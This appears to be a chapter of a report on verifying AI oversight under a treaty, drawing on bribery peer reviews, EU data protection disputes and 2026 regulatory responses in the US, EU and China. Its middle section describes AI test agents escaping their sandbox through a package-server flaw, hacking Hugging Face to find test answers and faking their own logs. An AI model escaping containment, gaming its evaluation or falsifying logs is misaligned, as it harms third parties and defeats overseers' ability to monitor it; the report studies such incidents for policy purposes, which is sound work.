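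This doesn't prove that security was a pretext, since the threat may have been serious and the director insisted that commercial arguments had not swayed him. But security, a permitted reason, and commercial interest, a forbidden one, both favoured dropping the case, and outsiders could not tell which had decided it. The examiners sensibly proposed that the stronger the economic motive for dropping a case, the more rigorously prosecutors should check the security argument. Reviewers can then ask about conduct, such as whom the prosecutors consulted and which alternatives they tried, instead of guessing at motives.

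Two campaign groups challenged the decision in court and won in April 2008. In *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008), the High Court of Justice found no evidence that anyone in government had seriously considered alternatives. In July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed the ruling. It held that the director had acted within his discretion by putting the protection of British lives first, according to the New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008). Baroness Hale agreed, but called it "extremely distasteful" that an independent official had felt obliged to give way to threats. The Lords did not settle what Article 5 means, so Britain won under its own law without showing that it had complied with the convention.

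### What the criticism achieved

That October the Working Group said it was "disappointed and seriously concerned". Britain had ratified the convention ten years earlier but had never successfully prosecuted a company for bribery (OECD, 2008). Its first conviction of an individual for foreign bribery had come only weeks before, when the head of a small security firm received a suspended sentence for paying two Ugandan officials £83,000.

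The review depended partly on luck. Britain left many of the examiners' 125 questions unanswered, including some about BAE, and the most revealing documents became public only because the campaigners had sued. Reviewers of an AI regulator could not count on such disclosures in a country where campaigners cannot sue the government, or where judges accept every claim of secrecy.

The Working Group asked Britain to report on its progress at every meeting. It also warned that foreign business partners and development banks might start checking British companies more carefully, which was probably the closest thing it had to a penalty. In 2010 Parliament passed the Bribery Act, which created a specific offence of bribing foreign officials and made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery. The act also removed the need for the attorney general's consent to each prosecution, as the reviewers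 had recommended. British prosecutors still use the act. In May 2026 the defence company Ultra Electronics agreed to pay £10 million in fines and £4.8 million in costs over alleged bribery in Oman and Algeria, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026).

The reviewers' criticism helped to change British law, but it was not the only cause. Britain's own Law Commission had proposed a new bribery law in 1998, a year before the first OECD review. Although the reviewers suggested reopening the Saudi investigation if circumstances changed, Britain never did. BAE's largest penalty came from the United States, which also had jurisdiction over the company. BAE pleaded guilty there in 2010 to conspiring to make false statements, partly about its Saudi business, and paid $400 million.

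The security exception also remains. Transparency International's *Mixed messages on fighting foreign bribery, says TI report* (2008) called on governments to close it, but a 2009 protocol still allows the attorney general to stop a case to protect national security.

### The leading enforcer pulls back

By the end of 2024 the parties had punished at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). Sixteen of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction. These totals are cumulative, so they would not fall even if a country stopped enforcing. The annual rate is more useful because it shows a decline, from about 30 people sanctioned a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024.

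The United States had brought more cases than any other party. On 10 February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against foreign bribery. His order, *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (White House, 2025), states that enforcement was impeding foreign policy, and its full title gives the purpose as furthering "American Economic and National Security". The American government made its economic argument publicly, whereas British ministers had made theirs in confidential letters. British campaigners said the pause was probably a breach of the convention, according to MLex's *US fraud law pause may breach OECD bribery convention, UK campaigners say* (2025).

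When the Working Group met a month later, other parties expressed concern and the group invited the United States to report back in June, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025). The group also agreed to write to the justice ministers of Norway and Spain about slow reforms and to summon Denmark's ambassador over late paperwork. The gentler response to the United States may have been reasonable so soon after the order, but Denmark would probably have faced more than a request for an update if it had paused its own bribery law.

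In June 2025 the US Justice Department issued guidelines that ended the pause but narrowed enforcement. The department told prosecutors to consider, for example, whether a foreign authority is willing and able to investigate the same conduct (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025*, 2025). In the second half of 2025, two companies settled bribery investigations and prosecutors charged a third (Arnold & Porter, *Global Anti-Corruption Insights*, 2026). Miller & Chevalier describe the pace of enforcement in mid-2026 as slow. In May 2026 the department asked a judge to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani, arguing that the matter was better left to India.

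Two months later the United States imposed a 25% tariff on Brazilian goods, giving as one of its reasons that Brazil did too little to combat bribery. If an AI treaty allowed trade penalties for weak supervision, a powerful party could likewise punish another country's lapses while relaxing its own enforcement.

Bonucci and Maia Daniel, one of whom was the OECD's legal director, think the American retreat should change how the reviews work. They argue that reviewers should judge a country by its current enforcement, not its reputation, because a lighter review for a country with a good record "relaxes scrutiny precisely where it has become most necessary". Aviation auditors may have made this mistake with the United States after its high score in 2007. Bonucci and Maia Daniel also point out that the reviews rely heavily on governments' self-reported figures, which are least reliable when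 a government has stopped enforcing. They want lawyers, campaigners and academics to submit evidence before each meeting, through organisations that could shield them from retaliation.

### The Irish regulator and its peers

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and many others chose Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for most of the largest technology companies. These companies are also big employers and taxpayers in Ireland.

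The other countries' regulators have some control over the result. When the Irish regulator finishes an investigation, it sends them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If the Irish regulator rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where each national regulator has a vote. The board needs a two-thirds majority, or a simple majority if it cannot reach two-thirds in time. Its ruling binds the Irish regulator, which must then issue the final decision in its own name.

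The board's rulings led to much larger fines.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, informing users (September 2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, advertising (January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, advertising (January 2023) | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook, data sent to the US (May 2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

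In the WhatsApp case, the board found more violations than the Irish regulator's draft had, and told the regulator to base the fine on all of them, not just the most serious. In the advertising cases, Meta, which owns all three services, argued that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users, so it did not need their consent. The Irish regulator's draft accepted this argument and proposed fines only for explaining the practice badly. The board rejected the argument, and without its decision Meta would have paid a smaller fine and kept the practice.

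The last case may be the least damaging to Ireland, although it looks the most lopsided. In its draft, the Irish regulator had already ordered Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, which could have cost the company far more than a fine, and it thought adding a fine would be disproportionate. Only four other authorities objected. The board told the regulator to start its calculation at no less than 20% of the legal maximum, which is 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Meta's turnover in 2022 was about €111 billion, so the maximum was about €4.4 billion, and the final fine was roughly 27% of that.

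### Can peers order an investigation?

In the advertising cases, the board also told the Irish regulator to open a new investigation into how Facebook and Instagram used sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. It gave a similar instruction about WhatsApp. The Irish regulator refused, objecting that the board could not order an independent authority to conduct an "open-ended and speculative" inquiry, and took the board to court.

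In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for the board. The power to order investigations matters more than the power to raise a fine, because without it a lead regulator could keep an awkward question from its peers by leaving it out of the file. But the Irish regulator had some grounds to object, because a board that can order investigations also decides how a national regulator's staff spend their time, even though it doesn't pay them.

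The board's ordinary procedure cannot start until the lead regulator produces a draft. The privacy group noyb complained about Facebook's and Instagram's advertising in May 2018, and the final decisions came more than four and a half years later. A regulator that wanted to protect a company could delay the draft. But in urgent cases, another country can act first on its own territory. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, banned Meta's personalised advertising there for three months in 2023 and fined the company 1 million kroner (about €90,000) a day for ignoring the ban. It then asked the board to make the ban permanent across Europe, and in October the board ordered the Irish regulator to impose one within two weeks.

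In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that tackles delay more directly. From April 2027, a lead regulator will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. It will also have to tell other regulators early in a case which issues it plans to examine, so that they can object before it spends years on the wrong ones. noyb argued that the new procedures were so complicated that they could slow cases down further. Even if the regulation works as intended, a complex case could take 27 months to reach a draft decision, which would be too slow for frontier AI.

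### How often was Ireland overruled?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2023 that the board had overruled three-quarters of the Irish regulator's decisions in EU-wide investigations. The regulator rejects this picture of its work. It says that its peers usually accept most of a draft decision, that decisions must be thorough enough to survive a company's appeal, and that it accounted for two-thirds of all data protection fines in Europe in 2022.

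Both sides' figures depend on what they count. Between 2020 and 2023 the board issued eight binding decisions on Irish drafts under its ordinary procedure. If any change to a draft counts as overruling, the board overruled Ireland in nearly all of them. In most of the eight, however, the Irish regulator had already found that the company broke the law, and its peers wanted it to find more violations or impose a larger fine. If overruling means rejecting the regulator's view of the main legal question, the total is much smaller, and the advertising cases are the clearest examples. The rate of overruling also depends on whether it includes cases that never reached the board because the other regulators agreed with Ireland, such as the €265 million fine against Meta in November 2022 over leaked user data.

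The regulator's fines for 2022 totalled a little over €1 billion, but its peers had forced it to demand almost a third of that. The total includes €390 million for advertising on Facebook and Instagram, for which the regulator's drafts had proposed at most €59 million. Companies have also appealed against most of the largest fines, and Ireland cannot collect a fine until its courts confirm it.

The disputes have since become rarer. Ireland fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, Meta €251 million that December and TikTok €530 million in May 2025, and no other regulator objected to any of the three drafts. Perhaps the Irish regulator became stricter because it expected its peers to overrule a weak draft. If so, the power to overrule influenced these decisions without being used, and a count of overrulings would miss that. The peers may instead have tired of long disputes, but fines this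 large make that explanation less likely.

### Would rival states accept either?

Overruling a state changes individual decisions more than criticizing it does. Within nine months of Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp, the company faced a fine at least four times as large as the one Ireland had proposed. The OECD's reviewers pressed Britain for more than ten years before it passed a new bribery law, and they never got it to reopen the BAE investigation.

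But the European board works under unusually good conditions. Its members apply the same law, share a market and accept the rulings of the same court. The companies in the largest disputes were also American or Chinese, so no European government saw its peers punish one of its own leading companies. The nearest exception is the French hotel group Accor, which paid €600,000 in 2022 after the board rejected France's proposed fine of €100,000. That case concerned marketing emails, so it is weak evidence of how France would react if its neighbours ordered it to penalise its leading AI developer. The EU has avoided this problem for the most capable general-purpose models by having the European Commission enforce its AI Act.

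The United States and China would almost certainly refuse to let a board that included the other country penalize their developers. Each would suspect the other of voting to slow down a competitor, and sometimes the suspicion would be right. A government that agreed to such a board could still ignore its orders, since no court could enforce them.

Rivals might accept criticism from each other, as many governments already do under the bribery convention, but the criticism would carry less weight. British officials could not easily dismiss Canada and France as enemies, but China could dismiss a report by an American examiner that way, and the United States could do the same with a Chinese one. The "consensus minus one" rule, which removes the veto of the country under review, would also be weaker in a divided group because a single ally could still block the report. An AI treaty could avoid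 this by letting independent experts publish their findings without a vote.

States might accept a board that could go beyond criticizing a regulator and order it to investigate a particular question and publish its reasons, but could not dictate the answer. The regulator would keep its independence. The government would keep control over penalties but could no longer keep the question from being investigated. Each of the other parties could then decide whether to restrict the company's access to its market or to chips, as countries do with airlines from states that supervise them badly.

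The treaty would probably need an exception for national security, because governments that regard their AI companies as strategic would not sign without one. They would also be tempted to use it constantly. The BAE case suggests some limits on its use. The treaty could require a state that invokes the exception to record whom it consulted and which alternatives it tried, and to reconsider the decision every few months.

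More importantly, the exception could excuse a state from prosecuting a developer without excusing it from stopping the violation. When Britain dropped the BAE investigation, the alleged bribes were mostly in the past. An unlicensed training run, however, might still be going on. A government could have a genuine reason to keep the details out of open court, but that would not justify letting the run continue. The treaty could let the state postpone or even abandon charges, provided that it stopped the run and let inspectors confirm that it had.

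## AI oversight in the United States, the European Union and China in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No treaty yet obliges governments to prevent such incidents, but a future treaty would depend on the same regulators that had to deal with this incident. How they learned of it and responded is some of the best evidence available on how well they supervise frontier developers.

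### The break-out that another company noticed

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off some of their usual safeguards. The agents' only outside connection was a server for installing software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that server, reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its database. The news site Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

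Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. On 16 July it announced that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified the attack on its package server on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that the company had already done so, and realised that its own models had carried out the intrusion, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

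In its announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The team did find it inside OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had caught the intruders days earlier. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and Meta later disclosed incidents too. Reuters then linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. No regulator is known to have found any of these incidents itself.

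### Below California's threshold

Within the United States, California comes closest to having a frontier AI regulator. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenues above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

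A California emergency services official told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for OpenAI to have to report it. Under the state's law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

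The state's view is open to challenge. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but the agents also faked their logs, so the exception may not apply. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether it did.

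A report might not have helped much anyway. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it had until 4 August to file, two weeks after it told the public. If the warning signs in May counted as a discovery, the report would have been due in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. What counts as discovery can therefore matter more than how many days a company has to report.

Outsiders also cannot see the incident reports that companies file, because the law exempts them from public records requests. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for providing no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI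 of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied it. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so treaty partners could not tell whether the office had cleared the company or never investigated it.

After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Fifteen other state attorneys general had already written to the company on 3 August, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told it to preserve its records and suggested that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. Alabama followed with a subpoena.

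A subpoena can force the company to hand over records it would prefer to keep private. When members of Congress asked OpenAI for information without one, it pointed them to material that was mostly public, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. The fifteen attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop testing its models' advanced hacking skills until it could do so safely. A pause would prevent another break-out from such a test, but if it lasted long, nobody would know how dangerous the next model was.

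OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The law has also inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. New York's version, the RAISE Act, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident, but developers still don't have to report incidents that fall outside the definition.

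These are state laws, but a treaty would bind the federal government. Under the international rules on state responsibility, a failure by California's officials would count as a failure by the United States. In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the federal government could be responsible to treaty partners for how states enforce laws that it is trying to overturn.

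### Federal intervention on unpublished criteria

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US federal government's main AI tester. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate their advanced models, but it cannot license a model or block a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand frontier models mostly work outside the agencies that have authority over those models.

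A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release, so that agencies can measure the models' hacking ability against a classified benchmark. Officials briefed the major companies on the finished framework on 4 August but do not plan to publish the details, according to the Center for AI Safety. The review is officially voluntary, but the government has tried several times to restrict access to individual frontier models. It once used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, out of concern that adversaries could bypass the model's safeguards.

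An intervention like that can cost a company a great deal, so the government is evidently willing to act against a leading developer. But a treaty partner could not tell from outside whether Washington had restricted a model because it was dangerous or because it came from Anthropic. Anthropic has been in several disputes with the administration, and in April the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at the company. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations.

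Some of the secrecy is justified. A published threshold for hacking ability could reveal what American agencies can do themselves, or which weaknesses worry them. That is a reason to classify the benchmark, but a much weaker reason to withhold the procedure, including who decides, by when, and whether a company can appeal.

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, but Congress could give federal supervision a stronger legal basis. A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. The department has relevant experience because its nuclear security agency has run classified tests on Anthropic's models since 2024. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a federal AI safety institute with regulatory powers.

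### What Brussels can demand

The European Union has the clearest powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It can also evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out these powers and the maximum fine, which is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing information or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself.

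Before August, the European Commission had to rely on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents shortly before they told the public, according to an official cited in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission therefore heard earlier than most authorities, but only after the damage was done and only because the companies chose to inform it. In August it sent its first information requests under the new powers to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

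OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. According to press reports cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. This is a good sign, because an office interested only in paperwork would have accepted the documents. The Commission's requests to leading developers covered, among other things, whether they run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

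On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or slip to January. The Commission itself said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then more than four months had passed since the disclosures, which is quick for a European investigation but slow relative to the pace of AI development.

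The companies may also have a legal defence. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. OpenAI's case involved two models. GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently already on the market, while the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. If the exemption holds, the Commission will have less power over the prototype, even though it is the more dangerous model.

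Staffing also limits the European Commission's AI Office. It had more than 140 employees in spring 2026, with just over 40 in its safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026). The office has more than 30 companies to question, so it has little more than one safety specialist for each. A panel of 60 independent experts helps, though most of its members have other jobs.

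The best-known targets so far are American, as in most of the largest data protection cases, so the Commission's treatment of Mistral, the leading French developer, would be a better test of its independence. The Commission does face pressure from the US government. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

A foreign government can read the AI Act and the training data summaries that developers must publish, and it can see which companies have signed the EU's code of practice. It cannot read the Commission's requests to companies or their replies. Employees can report violations to the AI Office through a secure channel, but the office keeps those reports confidential, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

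### China's public list of approved services

China supervises AI services before they reach the public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose chatbot or other generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC's public lists show which services have filed and which company offers each one, but not how they performed in the assessment.

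The assessment concentrates on what a model tells its users. In a 2024 document, China's cybersecurity standards committee instructed companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering risks such as political subversion, discrimination and false information. A completed filing is reasonable evidence that a company controls its chatbot's answers, but almost no evidence of whether it could contain an agent trying to escape.

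The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a hacking test like OpenAI's. California's law has much the same gap, and the EU's may too. All three jurisdictions wrote their main AI rules around products and public harm, but the agents escaped from tests inside the companies. A treaty on training runs would require regulators to supervise work that none of these laws clearly covers.

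China's cybersecurity rules might also apply. Since November 2025, they have required network operators to report serious incidents within hours, while California allows 15 days. A company in Hugging Face's position would probably have to report, but it is less clear that the developer whose agents attacked it would. KQED noted in July that no Chinese developer had disclosed a containment failure, and that this did not mean none had happened. The 2026 incidents therefore do not directly test China's regulators.

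In China, the CAC shares responsibility for AI with many other agencies, including the ministries for industry, science, public security and state security, and the state planning commission. Asia Society concludes that China still lacks a clearly empowered body for evaluating the risks of frontier models. CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, has technical expertise but no regulatory power, a gap similar to the one in the United States.

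Publicly visible enforcement mostly concerns content and unregistered services. In June 2025, for example, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse. That is a large number, but small apps are easy to act against.

### Do political priorities override the regulator?

Sceptics argue that China's regulators would give way whenever enforcement threatened a national goal, and *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* presents a scenario in which this happens gradually. Some evidence supports them. The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, which the state planning commission also signed, required them only to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT at the time,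 which may explain the change, but regulators in many countries also soften their drafts after companies object.

The rules that survived still delayed Baidu, a leading company, even though the government wanted Chinese AI to succeed. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it fully to the public until the end of August. The CAC has also fined a large technology company heavily. In 2022 it ordered the ride-hailing firm Didi to pay about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws.

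The Didi fine is good evidence that big companies do not simply control the CAC. It is weaker evidence that the CAC is independent of politics, because the investigation began days after Didi listed its shares in New York, reportedly against regulators' advice. The Baidu delay is better evidence of that independence because the regulator's caution conflicted with the government's economic ambitions, although Beijing also cares a great deal about what chatbots tell the public. Nobody outside China has seen the CAC stop a company over a safety concern that the leadership did not already share.

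Politics also seems to affect supervision in the United States, since CAISI lost its director and had its reports suspended. But journalists, courts and members of Congress can expose political interference there more easily than anyone can in China.

### Outside assessors, by invitation

Much of the detailed public evidence about the Hugging Face attack comes from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI invited to investigate. Their findings, published in late August, cover 26 June to 13 July. They leave out the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May and the days after 16 July when the company worked out what its agents had done. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had investigated the incident, which are the questions a regulator would most want answered.

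Both companies have since given outsiders longer-term access. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

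These arrangements may well reveal more than any government inspection has so far. Someone who works inside a company for months can notice that a monitoring system is switched off, or that engineers ignore its alerts, without having known to ask about it.

Unlike a bank, which cannot ask its examiners to leave, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to their assessors' access and could decline to renew it, perhaps just when a dangerous project made it most valuable. A developer with something to hide need not invite assessors at all. The assessors also cannot compel anyone to answer, fine the company or stop a training run.

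The bigger problem for a treaty partner is that no state has promised anything under the arrangement. If METR found a serious violation at Anthropic, the US government would have no duty under the agreement to act on it. The seabed mining judges' objection to relying on private contracts applies here too. A government could use the assessors by requiring every frontier developer to admit them and give the government's regulator their unredacted reports, but their access would then depend on law instead of the developers' consent.

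### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss these risks directly. They agreed on an AI dialogue at a Beijing summit in May 2026, and their officials held AI talks alongside trade negotiations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After a second summit, in Washington later that month, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

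On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight. He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models. A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had explained who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The announcements contain no terms for verification.

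Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a runaway American agent attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington explained quickly. But each government can pass on only what it knows. If the channel had existed in July, American officials could have reported on 16 July that unidentified AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. They could not have named OpenAI's models before 20 July, because OpenAI had not yet made the connection. No federal law required the company to tell them when it did.

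An absence of warnings through the channel would be as hard to interpret as a clean enforcement record. If China sent none for a year, its developers might have had no serious incidents, they might have hidden incidents from the CAC, or the CAC might have withheld them from Washington. American officials would have no agreed way to find out which.

### What a treaty partner could check today

The table sets out how much of each system is open to a foreign government that relies on public records.

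| Jurisdiction | What is documented | What an outsider can confirm | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | California's reporting law, voluntary federal testing, subpoenas to OpenAI | Companies' published safety frameworks, announced investigations, assessors' public reports | Incident reports filed with California, the federal criteria for restricting a model, what the subpoenas produced |
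| European Union | Powers to demand documents, test models and impose fines, with requests sent to more than 30 companies | Who has signed the code of practice, published summaries of training data, any formal proceedings | Companies' replies, the results of any model evaluations, whether the AI Act covers internal tests |
| China | Security assessment and filing for public services, campaigns against unlawful AI products | Whether a service is on the CAC's list, penalties that the authorities announce | Assessment results, incidents inside developers, which agency could stop a dangerous training run |

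## Proposals for checking AI oversight under a treaty

A foreign government cannot learn from public records what incidents companies report or how their models perform in official tests. A treaty could give it a right to some of that information. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, sets out a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. The article assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises. But a government that expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance would have reason to hide a run, so the other government would want strong evidence that the first one's regulator was looking for hidden runs.

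Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes making cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each state does better by complying, though no arrangement would make cheating impossible. Wagman, who chaired the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, also argues that evaluators inside companies solve the problem within the laboratory but not between rival states.

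### Certificates for governments

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. To earn a certificate, a country would need laws that meet international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. The organisation would probably also assess whether the country's regulatory system achieves defined results, as FATF does.

They sketch one set of standards with three kinds of licence. Developers would need a licence for each model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations. They would also need a company licence, which would depend partly on past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind, and their operators would have to account for every such chip they bought, turn away unlicensed customers and report who was training frontier models. Certifiers could then compare the developers'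 reports with the data centre operators' reports. If a developer had told the regulator about three runs and the operator had reported four, the certifiers could ask what the regulator had done about the fourth.

The organisation could also track where AI chips are and who owns them. That may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because certifiers would otherwise rely mostly on information from the government they were judging.

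Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims. The organisation could make these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that failed to apply them to an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Governments would then have to make a political effort to avoid punishing a violator, whereas they usually have to make one to impose a punishment.

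Secrecy and speed are the main reasons for certifying countries instead of companies, but even writing the standards could reveal secrets. A sensible compute threshold depends on how efficient the best algorithms are, so explaining a proposed threshold could reveal a breakthrough that a company has shared only with its own government. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining why, although other states would have less reason to accept it.

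Certifiers could approve a regulator's enforcement capacity even if the regulator had been captured and never used its powers against the country's largest developer. They would need to examine particular cases to find that out.

### If a large AI power fails

Governments would also dispute the ratings. The major powers all want aircraft to be safe, but their interests in AI diverge more, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would give the United States and China a reason to take part, but it could also let them vote on each other's certificates. One remedy would be to let professional assessors publish their findings without the board's approval and have the board decide only on trade restrictions.

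The largest AI powers could probably ignore those restrictions. If the United States lost its certificate, every certified country would have to stop importing American AI products or risk its own certificate. Most would find it easier to change the rule. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow, weakening or ending the agreement. Refusing to sell chips to the United States would not be much of a threat either, because American companies design most of them and Taiwan, which makes the most advanced ones, depends on the United States for its defence.

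The import ban would also be hard to apply, because customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car part with the help of an uncertified model.

Certification would therefore put the most pressure on middle-sized countries that import chips and host data centres for foreign customers. This would be useful because developers may turn to such countries to escape stricter rules at home. For the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, a certificate would mainly provide information, and its value would depend on the evidence behind it.

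### Checking the computing directly

Direct verification would give treaty partners evidence that does not come from the regulator. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the checking state would probably prefer this because the information is more reliable, while the state being checked would probably prefer indirect verification to protect its secrets. The paper does not recommend one over the other, but its technical details assume direct verification.

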